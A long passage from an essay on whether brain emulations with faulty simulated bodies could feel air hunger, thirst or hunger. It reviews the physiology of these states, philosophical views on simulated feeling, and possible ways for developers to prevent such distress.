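The software for the brain and the software for the body may run at different speeds. When Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed large neural simulations in 2008, most ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than real brains. They wrote that a slow emulation would need an environment slowed to match. The simulated body would need to be slowed too.

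A small mismatch between the brain's clock and the body's can have the same effect as the faulty lungs in the worked example. Suppose the body's clock runs 25 percent faster than the brain's. If the brain triggers breaths at its usual rate, the body takes 20 percent fewer breaths per minute of its own time. PaCO2 again rises to 50 mmHg, unless the brain can compensate by triggering breaths faster. If the body's clock ran a hundred times faster, breathing faster could not make up the difference. Even if the brain triggered a breath every five seconds by its own clock, the body would go more than eight minutes between breaths. Thirst and hunger would also build up a hundred times too fast.

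A simulated body that ran too slowly would delay relief. If it ran ten times slower than the brain, the usual wait of 10 to 15 minutes for a drink to enter the body's fluids would feel like around two hours to the brain, and thirst would probably return before the water arrived. Calories from a meal would be delayed in the same way.

Delays can also make breathing unstable. Some people with heart failure take deep breaths that gradually become shallower, pause, and then start the cycle again. One reason is that their blood takes longer to travel from the lungs to the chemical sensors, so the brainstem corrects for a level of carbon dioxide that has already changed. A lag between the brain emulation and the body simulation could have the same effect, and air hunger might come and go as the breathing changes.

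Pausing only the brain program or only the body program creates states that no living body can be in. If the body were paused just after breathing out while the brain kept running, carbon dioxide would stay at its normal level, but the brain would receive no stretch signals from the lungs. *Air Hunger* points out that researchers cannot hold a person steadily at a low carbon dioxide level with very little breathing unless a machine removes the gas from the blood. So nobody knows how bad the feeling would be. The normal respiratory drive would continue with nothing to relieve it, which suggests at least some air hunger. A paused body could not relieve thirst or hunger either, although neither need would grow.

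If the brain stopped while the body kept running, the brain would restart in a body that had not breathed, drunk or eaten in the meantime. Restoring an old copy of the brain could cause similar distress. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma's developers often return it to earlier, more productive states. Unless they restored the body to the matching state too, a brain saved when it was comfortable could resume in a badly dehydrated body.

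### Badly fitted synapses

An emulated brain could also produce the neural activity of air hunger, thirst or hunger while its simulated body worked perfectly, if the brain model was wrong. Mineault explains that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to estimate these values, as Philip Shiu's team did for the fly.

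Recordings of brain activity help modellers choose a model's settings, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine those settings uniquely. Different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. An emulation fitted to recordings from people resting comfortably might match every recording and still respond wrongly to a slight rise in carbon dioxide.

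The animal evidence is strongest for thirst, since mice will work to stop artificial activation of their thirst cells. In an emulation, synapses that excited those cells too strongly could have a similar effect. Drinking might still help, because relief signals from the mouth and gut could partly quiet the cells. Overactive AgRP neurons would make an emulation seek food, though activity in these cells seems only mildly unpleasant to mice.

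The breathing circuit is over-sensitive in several diseases. Dempsey and Welch report that carotid bodies can become too active in heart failure, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, even when the blood contains enough oxygen. In heart failure, this contributes to unstable breathing and to excessive breathing during exercise.

The effect of breathing harder would depend on where the fault was. If the brainstem's drive to breathe was too strong, an emulation with responsive lungs would breathe more, and the extra lung stretch would relieve some or all of the air hunger. If the fault was higher up, for example in the connections to the insula, breathing harder might not help. Correcting the simulated blood would not help much either, because the blood did not cause the air hunger.

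### A body the brain does not expect

The faults so far cause distress by making the brain respond as if something were lacking. Van den Bergh, Witthöft and colleagues, in *Symptoms and the body*, propose a broader account, in which a bodily symptom is the brain's best guess about the causes of the signals it receives. The brain compares those signals with predictions based on experience. The difference between them is called the prediction error. What the person feels depends on how much weight the brain gives to the prediction and how much to the signals, and the weight reflects how precise each one is. In the simplest mathematical version:

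*perceived state = (prediction × its precision + signal × its precision) ÷ the sum of the two precisions*

Imagine that the brain predicts a breathlessness of 0 out of 10, while the signals from the body correspond to 8. If the prediction is three times as precise as the signals, the person feels a breathlessness of 2. If the signals are three times as precise, the person feels 6. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

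Van den Bergh and colleagues treat the values the body needs to survive, such as a normal level of carbon dioxide, as predictions built in by evolution. Automatic regulation corrects most departures from these values. Only a strong or persistent error reaches awareness and drives the person to act. For severe air hunger, this account leads to much the same forecast as the comparison of drive and relief.

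An emulated brain would keep any predictions about bodily signals it had learned from the original body, so a simulated body could be healthy and still feel wrong. An unfamiliar heartbeat or an unusually quiet gut might produce a vague sense of illness, even with plenty of air, water and food. This feeling should fade as the brain updates its predictions, if the emulation can learn.

Crude signals could also give expectations more influence on what a person feels. Van den Bergh and colleagues compare this to seeing in the dark, when people are more likely to mistake a stranger for the friend they are waiting for. An emulated person who kept thinking about having no lungs might feel breathless even though the simulated blood was normal. Someone who expected to feel well might hardly notice a moderate fault.

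Symptoms might outlast the fault that caused them. In a series of experiments, Van den Bergh and others repeatedly had people breathe a harmless smell in air rich in carbon dioxide. Some participants later had symptoms when they breathed the smell in ordinary air. This happened only with unpleasant smells, and only in people prone to negative emotions or patients with medically unexplained symptoms. If the same applies to emulations, someone who had learned to associate breathlessness with a particular virtual room might still feel breathless there after their simulated lungs were repaired.

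Symptoms can be only loosely related to the state of the body. In two large studies of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the correlations between obstructed airflow and breathlessness were only 0.28 and 0.36, so airflow explained roughly a tenth of the differences between patients. *Symptom Perception From a Predictive Processing Perspective* uses the same theory to explain why asthma symptoms can be closely or only loosely related to measurements of the disease. But airflow is a poor measure of the signals that cause air hunger. When Banzett and colleagues secretly changed the carbon dioxide levels of paralysed volunteers, the volunteers' ratings of air hunger followed those levels closely. Van den Bergh and colleagues accept that symptoms usually match the body well when a problem is acute and localised. Their account is therefore more useful for mild, lasting or vague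 faults than for sudden suffocation.

The theory also makes no firm prediction about missing signals. A brain that expected a signal and received none might register a large error, or it might treat the absence as unreliable and fall back on its expectation that all was well. Without an independent measure of precision, the theory fits either result.

### Why a fault might do no harm

Many existing brain models are too simple to be affected by a missing relief signal. Neurons in models like the virtual fly's are silent without input, so signals such as leptin and lung stretch would have no activity to suppress. A false signal could still cause problems, for example if programmers left the oxygen level at zero and the simulated carotid bodies fired.

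This protection would disappear in a more faithful emulation. Dempsey and Welch explain that the brainstem generates the basic rhythm of breathing without any input from the body or higher brain regions. A model whose neurons were all silent without input could not breathe for itself, so an emulation that could breathe for itself would already have a respiratory drive.

An emulation might also adapt to a wrong constant, as the ventilator patients adapted to more carbon dioxide, so the table above may overstate the lasting effects of a small error. However, the patients' carbon dioxide rose gradually, and to a level that is normal for other people, so their adaptation is little evidence that an emulation would adapt to a sudden jump to 50 mmHg.

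Adaptation can also increase the distress. Surgically removing the carotid bodies weakens the breathing response to carbon dioxide, but Dempsey and Welch report that the part of the response driven by the brain's own sensors returns to normal after several months. An emulation that was insensitive to a lack at first might become sensitive to it later. None of these changes would happen in an emulation with fixed synapses.

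Very large faults might stop the emulated brain from working in an organised way. Sandberg told Ars Technica that activity unlike anything in the real animal would suggest the simulation was not close to it. He said activity like an epileptic seizure would probably mean there was no consciousness, though he found this case closer to being worrying. Seizures that stay in one part of the brain are less reassuring, because those that begin in the insula can make people feel their throat tighten.

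Extremely high carbon dioxide levels would also make a living person lose consciousness. Lungs that delivered 56 to 67 percent too little air would, by the equation, raise PaCO2 to between 90 and 120 mmHg, the range in which adults pass out. But an emulation would pass out only if its programmers had modelled how carbon dioxide affects neurons throughout the brain, as well as how it affects the sensors that control breathing.

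An emulation may need a long period of adjustment before it works well. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, Emma needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before its thinking resembles a dream or psychosis, and about another million before it becomes coherent. The numbers are invented, but a real emulation tuned by trial and error would probably pass through similar stages. The circuits for breathing and thirst are older and simpler than those for reasoning, so they might start working while much of the brain and its simulated body were still faulty.

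## Would an emulation feel a simulated lack of air, water or food?

Nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a brain made of software can feel thirst, and no experiment has settled the question. Whether the body has to be real is a separate question. Evidence from people and mice suggests that it doesn't, because a false signal can make a living creature thirsty. A common reason for doubt, that simulated water is not wet and so a simulated lack of it should not make anyone thirsty, treats these two questions as one.

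### Searle's thirsty computer

The philosopher John Searle used thirst to argue against a position he called "strong AI", which holds that the mind is a computer program, that the biology of the brain is irrelevant to it, and that any machine that can pass for a person in conversation really has a mind. He attributed this position to Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett in a review of their anthology *The Mind's I*, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1982.

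Searle's argument has four steps:

1. In an animal, the kidneys trigger the production of angiotensin, which acts on the hypothalamus and makes neurons fire. This firing is a large part of what causes thirst.
2. A computer can reproduce the formal pattern of these events, just as it can for a fire or for the production of milk.
3. A simulated fire burns nothing down, and simulated lactation produces no milk.
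4. So a program that simulates thirst gives no reason to think that the computer is thirsty, even if it prints "Boy, am I thirsty!"

Searle conceded that the electrical properties of a particular computer might happen to reproduce some of the brain's powers. But strong AI holds that the right program is enough for a mind, whatever hardware runs it. Searle therefore imagined a machine made of old beer cans and powered by windmills, in which cans bang together wherever neurons would fire. When the program finishes, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Strong AI implies that this machine must be thirsty, which Searle thought absurd.

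The third step is only an analogy, and it depends on thirst resembling fire, which is the point in dispute. In Searle's separate Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following written rules, but understands none of the answers. Searle wrote that someone could likewise work through the thirst program by hand without getting thirsty.

This is convincing about a program that only prints a complaint, but less convincing about a brain emulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's answer to a simulation that copies every nerve firing. In his example, the person in the room opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle found it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. But the argument now rests on an intuition that plumbing can't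 think and, as the encyclopedia notes, no longer on what the person in the room fails to understand. This intuition is weak evidence, since brain tissue doesn't look capable of thirst either.

### Dennett's reply

In June 1982 The New York Review of Books printed a reply from Dennett, with Searle's response. Dennett mainly argued that a whole can have properties its parts lack. The stomach digests a pizza, for example, but only the whole person enjoys it. Likewise, the whole room might understand Chinese although the person inside it doesn't. Searle accepted that a whole can have such properties, but replied that the whole room still has no way of attaching meaning to its symbols.

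Dennett's point implies that if anyone was thirsty, it would be the emulated person, not the processor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related "virtual mind" reply, in which a running program creates an agent distinct from the machine, much as one game console can run two characters with different abilities. So whether the emulated person feels thirst doesn't depend on whether the computer needs water.

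Dennett also pointed out that a program running on a machine has real effects, as when a computer controls an oil refinery. Searle had agreed in conversation that a suitable computer could, in principle, control everything a human body does. Dennett asked what further power a brain could have, and where that power's physical effects would show up.

Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed but work on different internal principles. Two systems could therefore behave identically although only one had a mind. This is a good reason not to judge by behavior alone, but it is a weaker objection to an emulation, which copies the brain's internal principles down to some level of detail. To show that an emulation couldn't feel thirst, Searle would have to identify something below that level that thirst requires. His demand for "causal powers"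 equivalent to the brain's doesn't specify what that is.

### A false signal can cause real thirst

Searle's example of thirst starts in the kidneys, but in the June exchange he placed the feeling itself in the brain. He said that the activity of neurons causes thirst, and that thirst is a feature of the brain as liquidity is a feature of a large number of water molecules. On that account, injecting the hormone could also cause thirst, so the example doesn't depend on a computer having no kidneys and no shortage of water.

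The April review describes a similar case, in which the connections between a Chinese speaker's neurons break and a tiny, very fast demon makes every connection for her at the right moment. Searle thought that she would still understand Chinese, as long as this fully restored her brain's powers. He accepts an artificial step in the process if a real brain does the rest.

Physiological evidence supports the same conclusion, because the signals that cause thirst and hunger can occur when the body lacks neither water nor food. People with heart failure can be thirsty despite excess fluid, children without leptin are ravenous despite their body fat, and mice that have drunk their fill will work to end artificially induced thirst.

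Suppose a machine kept a living person's blood well supplied with oxygen, while electrodes on the nerves from the lungs and on the brain's chemical sensors carried signals from a software body. If the software set the simulated body's carbon dioxide at 50 mmHg and never let its lungs expand, the person would very probably feel severe air hunger. Nobody has done this, but it would be a small extension of the experiments on paralysed volunteers.

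The reverse case is an emulated brain connected to a real body that is short of water. Searle would still deny that the emulation could feel the lack, because it is a program. In his view, replacing the body with software matters much less than replacing the brain.

### Is thirst a matter of organisation?

The main alternative to Searle's view is computational functionalism, which *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) defines as the view that consciousness arises when the right kinds of computation occur. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell which properties a simulation can reproduce. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives a change in what a system's parts are made of, as long as the whole pattern of cause and effect among them stays the same.

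Digestion depends on more than the pattern of interactions among a gut's parts. If metal parts gradually replaced the gut while keeping that pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. A hurricane also depends on more than its pattern, because it needs wind and air. The same is true of the body's need for water, since a simulated body needs no real water. But the feeling of thirst might depend only on the pattern of interactions in the brain, in which case a good enough simulation of a thirsty brain would be thirsty.

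Chalmers argues that feelings would carry over to an emulation. His example is seeing red and blue, but the argument can be applied to thirst. Suppose that a brain of neurons feels thirst, that a silicon brain with exactly the same organisation feels nothing, and that the first is changed into the second a few neurons at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two brains that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but feel different amounts of thirst. Now suppose that both versions of the differing part are installed in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch makes the thirst fade or return, yet the person keeps reaching for water and never remarks on any change, because both versions affect the rest of the brain identically. Chalmers finds it implausible that a feeling could come and go without the person being able to notice, and concludes that feeling depends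 on organisation.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, objects that nobody could make the replacement parts. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too. This is a fair objection to swapping neurons for chips but a weaker one to emulation, because software could calculate how the waste affects a neuron's firing without producing any.

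A more basic weakness is that the argument assumes noticing a change means reacting to it. Someone who thinks that feelings can vary independently of everything the brain does will accept the strange result that the thirst could disappear unnoticed. Harnad (2012) rejects Chalmers's conclusion more directly in *The causal topography of cognition*, arguing that computation can simulate the causal structure of thought without having it.

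Some defenders of simulated minds reply to Searle that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person in it. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that this assumes a simulated person can feel. He is right, but Searle's comparison with fire assumes that a simulated person can't, so neither analogy is evidence about whether an emulation would feel thirst.

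### Does the feeling need a living body?

Several researchers think that feelings are closely connected to staying alive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) helps to separate two versions of this view. In one, feelings require functions that organisms have, such as maintaining themselves and regulating an internal state. In the other, feelings require the biological material or processes themselves. A simulated metabolism could satisfy the first requirement but not the second.

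Seth thinks consciousness requires life. On this account, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive, and it predicts the body's condition in order to control it. This helps explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad, and it would explain thirst equally well. The same regulation extends down to individual cells, which constantly rebuild their own materials, something computers don't do. In the essay on conscious AI, Seth writes that no simulation of a brain and body, however detailed, would produce consciousness unless consciousness is a matter of computation. On Seth's view, then, even an accurate simulation of metabolism would not make an emulation conscious.

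Seth concedes that there is no conclusive argument for this position and that most experts don't share it. The position also doesn't rule out every machine, since one made of other materials might still be alive in the relevant sense. Kleiner comments in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, those properties can't explain why consciousness would require life.

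*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for a more precise criterion: a living system makes and repairs its own parts, including its means of predicting the world. In an emulation, simulated cells could repair other simulated cells, but engineers would still have to maintain the computer. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) adds that the hardware has no interest in whether the program survives. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle whether the emulated animal could have an interest in surviving, since a thirsty animal has one even though the atoms in its neurons don't.

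Antonio and Hanna Damasio have argued that feelings such as hunger and thirst were the first conscious states, and that these feelings depend on unusually close contact between nerves and body. Many of the nerve fibres that sense the body's internal state have little or no insulation, and in some places the usual barrier between blood and nerve tissue is missing, so the body's chemistry can act on neurons directly. No simulation could provide this contact if it has to be chemical. If it only requires that body and nerves influence each other, a simulated body could provide it when its blood chemistry acted on the emulated neurons in detail. A body represented by only a few numbers would be a doubtful case, even though it could still drive the brain's thirst circuits.

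In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots out of soft, easily damaged materials and making them responsible for keeping themselves intact. They thought such machines might have something equivalent to feelings, because what happened to them would matter to their survival. Software can reproduce some of this risk, even though a simulated body can't tear or burn. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, calls an agent vulnerable if its surroundings can damage its senses, its decision-making or its ability to act, and mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Simulated agents can have both properties to some degree. The paper is about how machines might learn and come to care for others, and it doesn't establish that a vulnerable machine would feel anything.

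An emulation whose simulated neurons died without oxygen would be mortal in this sense, at least if nobody kept a backup. But a theory that required the risk of death would imply that an emulation kept thirsty for as long as the program ran could not feel thirst, though that looks like the worst case. This is hard to accept, because people can feel intolerable air hunger in a laboratory while they are safe. A defender of the theory could answer that those people belong to a species that evolved under constant risk, but an emulated human brain would be a copy of a brain with the same history.

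Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, is the most open to artificial feelings. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he argues that feeling arises in the upper brainstem and tells an organism how well it is meeting its needs. The book ends with a plan to build an artificial agent that would have needs of its own and might feel them. On his view, a simulated metabolism could therefore give an agent felt needs, if the agent really had to regulate it. An emulated brainstem that had difficulty correcting its carbon dioxide level would be close to the central case of feeling in his theory.

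The difficulty for Solms, and for anyone who asks only for organism-like functions, is that simple regulation is very easy to program. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a formula for an artificial agent's reward:

*reward = success at the task − λ × cost of internal deviation*

The penalty rises as internal variables such as energy leave their preferred range, and λ sets how much this matters. If the agent scores 10 for a task, the penalty is 3 and λ is 2, its reward is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. As its energy runs low, the agent will give up some success at the task to recharge. Candia-Rivera states that none of this implies subjective experience, and it would be odd to think that a few such variables could suffer. A theory that accepts simulated needs has to specify what else is necessary, for example the brainstem's particular way of weighing one need against another.

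### The hardware might decide

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, locates consciousness in the physical causes and effects within a system. Its central quantity, phi, measures roughly how much of a system's causal structure would be lost if it were divided into parts. A brain has a high phi because its neurons constantly influence one another. Under the theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the computer's circuits, not on what the program represents.

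In an ordinary computer, each component affects only a few others at a time, so supporters of the theory expect it to have very little consciousness, whatever program it runs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Graham Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer can match another system's functions completely without sharing its experience. On this view, simulating the metabolism in more detail would make no difference, because it would only add code.

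The same emulation might feel thirst on a machine whose physical components were connected as neurons are. Its owner could then start or end its thirst by moving it between machines, without changing what it said. Critics see this as a reason to doubt the theory, because no behavior or report could reveal the difference. It is at least a reason not to rely on the theory alone when deciding how to treat an emulation.

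### When a simulation counts as the real thing

Kanai and Ma argue that a simulation can be conscious, but they accept much of the criticism of bad simulations and agree that neither a film of a brain nor a table of stored answers is conscious. In their view, consciousness depends on whether the machine's own physical states play the same causal roles as the brain's, including how those states would respond to interference.

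They illustrate this with a system of two values, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1:

*next x = y*

*next y = 1 if x and u differ, otherwise 0*

Three machines can produce the same output, x, in different ways. The first keeps x and y in two memory cells and updates them at every step. The second uses a long chain of components, each of which works only once. The third looks up the output in a stored table. Only the first has a lasting part that corresponds to y. Holding that part at 1 changes everything that follows, just as holding y at 1 would in the original system. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the first machine has the original's internal organisation.

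By this standard, playing back a recording of a suffocating brain's activity would not recreate its air hunger. A running emulation might, because its activity would change if its simulated lungs began to expand. If feeling depends on bodily regulation, the brain and body have to be reproduced together, so Kanai and Ma would include a virtual body in the system, along with its timing and feedback. They would require a flesh body only if someone could show what the flesh contributes.

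Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then any machine with the same organisation has the same conscious properties. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness does depend on it, or that ordinary computers can have it. They disagree with integrated information theory about which parts of a computer to count, and about the theory's rule that only one level of description in a system can be conscious. Their result mostly shifts the burden of proof to anyone who denies that an emulation can feel, who then has to name what it lacks rather than just say that it is a simulation.

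The result compares a simulation with a conscious original, but a badly made simulated body may not match any healthy person, so it should be compared with a person who has the same fault. An emulation that breathes at a fixed rate, for example, should be compared with a volunteer on a ventilator set to a fixed rate. Some faults, such as a body that runs a hundred times faster than its brain, have no human counterpart. Even if emulations can feel, nobody can say with confidence how those faults would feel.

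### Is an urgent command enough for suffering?

A conscious emulation might register a need for water without minding it. The philosopher Colin Klein's account of pain in *What the Body Commands* (2015) helps explain how. Klein argues that pain is a command to protect part of the body, and that hunger and thirst are commands to eat and drink. Air hunger would presumably be a command to breathe. Such commands resemble the compelling intention in Denton's definition of a primordial emotion.

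If thirst is a command to drink, as Klein's theory holds, it has the same force whether or not any water is missing. A command can be badly timed, but it can't be false in the way that a report can. Thirst in a simulated body would be a kind of mistake if thirst were a report of a lack of water. Klein's theory therefore fits the evidence that false signals cause real urges.

Not every such command is necessarily a form of suffering, and Klein distinguishes pain from suffering. Klein discusses pain asymbolia, a rare condition, usually following brain damage, in which people say they are in pain but don't seem to mind. Klein suggests that these patients have stopped caring about their bodies in the ordinary way, so the command no longer motivates them.

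The mouse experiments also suggest that an urge can occur without being unpleasant, since some kinds of stimulation made mice drink or eat eagerly but did not make them work to stop the stimulation.

Critics of Klein's theory ask why a command should hurt. A shouted order isn't painful, and people take painkillers even when they are already resting an injured leg. Pain seems to need something more, perhaps a wish for the feeling itself to stop or a sense of being in a bad state. An urge that can't be satisfied may also turn into suffering as it grows. This last idea fits air hunger, since volunteers feel little of it when they are free to breathe more. If it is right, a simulated body that ignored the brain's commands would be worse than one that only sent a false signal.

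But having a command it can't carry out can't be enough to make a system suffer. A program that keeps trying to open a missing file has such a command, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. Klein's theory explains what kind of state thirst is in a creature that can feel, but it doesn't cover which creatures can feel.

### What this means for a fly and for a person

The table applies each view to a virtual fly like the one from Eon Systems and to a detailed human emulation on an ordinary computer. Most of these thinkers have not discussed either case, so the entries are inferences from their theories.

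| View | Virtual fly | Human emulation short of simulated water |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Not thirsty | Not thirsty because of its program; the hardware would need the brain's causal powers |
| Chalmers | Could feel only what a real fly feels, and only if the model keeps the fly's organisation | Thirsty, if the copy is detailed enough |
| Seth | Feels nothing, even if living flies do | Feels nothing |
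| Antonio and Hanna Damasio | Feels nothing, since its brain has no contact with a body's chemistry | Depends on whether simulated chemistry can replace the real kind |
| Man and Damasio | Has nothing at stake | Possibly thirsty, if the lack could damage it |
| Solms | Has no needs to feel | Probably thirsty, if it has to regulate its own water |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no feeling on ordinary chips | Little or no feeling on ordinary chips |
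| Kanai and Ma | Undecided, but the model omits much of the fly's organisation | Thirsty, if feeling depends on organisation and the computer reproduces it |
| Klein | At most a command to feed | A command to drink, if it can feel at all; suffering takes something more |

None of these views gives much reason to think that the 2026 fly is thirsty. Its makers don't describe a store of water that could run low, and its simple neurons probably keep too little of a real fly's organisation for a functionalist to think it feels thirst. A better model with working hunger and thirst cells would remove these reasons for doubt. But it would still be uncertain whether living flies feel thirst, and on most functionalist views a copy of a fly could feel no more than the fly does.

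The human case is different because people certainly feel thirst and air hunger. If the right organisation is enough for feeling, a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain would feel them too, even with a crude simulated body. The strongest reasons for thinking it would feel nothing concern what its brain is made of, or whether it is alive. These reasons apply equally to an emulation with a flawless simulated body, so they also cast doubt on whether it could feel pleasure, pain or relief.

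## Could the distress be detected and prevented?

Developers would have to decide how to treat an emulation before anyone knew whether it could feel. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals. According to BioEdge, the principle is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experimenter would then need as good a reason to pinch an emulated mouse's tail as a living one's. Sandberg suggested using virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems.

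The principle covers air hunger, thirst and hunger as well as pain, but most of the practical suggestions don't. Other remedies would probably work better, although each could change how the brain behaves. Software could monitor an emulation for the brain activity that accompanies distress in people and animals, but detecting that activity would not show that the emulation felt anything.

### What remains without pain signals

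Removing nociception would leave the main signals for air hunger, thirst and hunger in place, because none of them signals injury. The brain has its own sensors for carbon dioxide and blood concentration, hunger hormones reach the hypothalamus through the blood, and the carotid bodies signal through the glossopharyngeal nerves.

People born unable to feel pain come closest to a test. Human Disease Genes, a reference site, describes people with mutations in the gene SCN9A who feel no pain from their internal organs, even in childbirth. Their other bodily senses are normal, and the automatic control of their organs shows no sign of trouble. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that five people with a different mutation had the full range of emotions, including painful ones.

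A third condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA), prevents sweating as well as pain. Indo explains in *NGF-dependent neurons and neurobiology of emotions and feelings* that people with CIPA lack nerve cells that need a particular growth factor to survive. These probably include most of the cells that carry signals from the internal organs through the spinal cord. But signals about stretch and chemistry mainly enter the brain through other nerves, including the vagus and glossopharyngeal. Indo thinks some cells in those two nerves probably need the growth factor too, so CIPA may remove other sensations as well as pain.

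There seems to be no published test of air hunger in any of these people, but indirect evidence suggests that they still feel thirst and hunger. Doctors describe the usual dangers as burns, broken bones and self-inflicted bites, along with overheating in CIPA. If losing pain also meant losing thirst and hunger, dehydration and starvation should be on that list.

Familial dysautonomia, another inherited disorder that dulls pain, is a less useful test because it also disrupts the automatic control of many organs, as *Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies* explains. Any change in these patients' air hunger, thirst or hunger could come from that disruption.

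Pain and air hunger have more in common higher in the brain. Dangers and colleagues note that the two share several neural networks, and scans show activity in the insula during both. Leaving out the pain systems could therefore mean removing these shared regions too, which might reduce air hunger. But pain can remain unpleasant after extensive damage to these regions, so nobody knows which ones a developer would have to remove.

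Developers can copy a circuit without understanding it, so they could build an emulation capable of suffering without knowing how to bypass its pain centres. Ars Technica suggested otherwise, arguing that anyone who knows enough to build a brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass them.

### Keeping bodily signals at satisfied values

The simplest remedy is to give the brain the signals it would receive from a body that has just breathed, drunk and eaten. Banzett's paralysed volunteers felt little or no air hunger when a ventilator kept their carbon dioxide at about 35 mmHg. Holding the value constant would also be fairly realistic, since a healthy person's arterial carbon dioxide pressure barely changes during moderate exercise.

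Normal blood gases wouldn't prevent all breathlessness. Exercise increases the drive to breathe partly through the brain's movement commands and signals from the limbs. Children who can't respond to carbon dioxide still feel breathless when they exercise hard. An emulation that ran upstairs could become air hungry if its simulated lungs failed to expand. To prevent hunger, the software would have to supply the signals of a full gut as well as normal blood sugar. If the fault lay in the emulated synapses, correct signals from the body might not help.

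Preventing hunger and thirst entirely would also remove the motivation they provide. Researchers often train mice by restricting their water and rewarding them with small drinks. An emulated mouse that was never thirsty would have little reason to do the task, so it couldn't replace a living mouse in that experiment. Hunger also affects what animals learn to like and which places they return to. An emulated person might function well without hunger, but nobody knows how a brain adapted to regular meals would change after years without appetite.

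Developers could instead let the simulated body's values vary within limits. With breathing fixed, air hunger begins at an average carbon dioxide pressure of 43 mmHg, so a ceiling of 42 mmHg would allow some variation without much distress. Because this threshold varies widely between people, each emulation would need its own ceiling.

### Supplying relief signals

Relief signals could reduce the distress without meeting the underlying need. Air hunger is much milder when a person can breathe freely, so letting the simulated lungs expand as far as the brainstem commands would remove most of it. The software could also compare each commanded breath with the one achieved and add lung-stretch signals whenever the gap grew. It would have to act early, because air hunger takes several breaths to respond.

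This would work less well for thirst and hunger. Signals from the mouth quickly relieve both, but the relief fades if no water or calories follow. The software would also have to imitate the gut and correct the blood values, which amounts to meeting the simulated need.

If relief arrived regardless of what an emulation did, the emulation would learn nothing from it about finding water or food. Such relief could also hide a fault. If stretch signals kept an emulation comfortable while its carbon dioxide rose to 80 mmHg, a brief interruption in those signals could cause severe air hunger.

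### Silencing the cells that signal a lack

Developers could also silence the neurons that signal a lack. In 2005 several laboratories destroyed the AgRP neurons of adult mice. Their methods and results differed somewhat, but *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reports that they all found that the mice ate so little that their lives were in danger.

Mice can survive without AgRP neurons if researchers feed them. *Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* describes an experiment in which researchers pumped liquid food into the stomachs of mice, raised the amount until the mice gained weight, and then destroyed these neurons. The mice lived and kept gaining weight, but they put on less fat than mice with intact neurons, so these neurons also affect how the body uses fuel.

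A simulated body can receive nutrients without eating, so an emulation without AgRP activity needn't starve, but it might not feel pleasantly full. In 2009 Qi Wu, Richard Palmiter and colleagues found that AgRP neurons normally inhibit cells in the parabrachial nucleus, and that a drug that replaced this inhibition kept mice eating after the neurons died. Some parabrachial cells respond to illness and suppress appetite, so permanently silencing AgRP neurons might replace hunger with something like nausea. This is speculative, and brief silencing seems harmless or even pleasant, since hungry mice preferred a chamber where Betley's team had silenced their AgRP neurons.

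The age at which AgRP neurons are lost also matters. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* (2026) describes mice that lost them soon after birth and survived to adulthood, presumably because their young brains compensated. An emulation of an adult brain would be more like mice that lose these neurons as adults, at least at first.

Silencing the respiratory drive would stop the emulation's breathing commands. A better target might be the pathways that link breathing to alarm. Yackle's mice became unusually calm after losing one of these pathways. Nobody knows whether silencing them would reduce air hunger, and developers would still have to find the equivalent cells in a human brain.

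### Imitating opioids

A virtual local anaesthetic would only block signals of injury, but opioids such as morphine also act on the brain. Banzett, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Using Laboratory Models to Test Treatment*, tested morphine on air hunger. They restricted the breathing of six healthy volunteers and found the carbon dioxide level at which each rated their discomfort at 60 percent of the scale, typically 8.5 mmHg above their resting level. The volunteers then received intravenous morphine and a placebo on separate days, without knowing which was which.

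At the same carbon dioxide level, morphine reduced the six volunteers' median discomfort by 65 percent, from 60 to about 21 percent of the scale. The placebo had no effect. When the volunteers could breathe freely, morphine reduced their breathing by only 28 percent, and how much it fell did not predict how much relief they got. Morphine may therefore weaken the feeling itself as well as the respiratory drive, though six people are too few to be sure.

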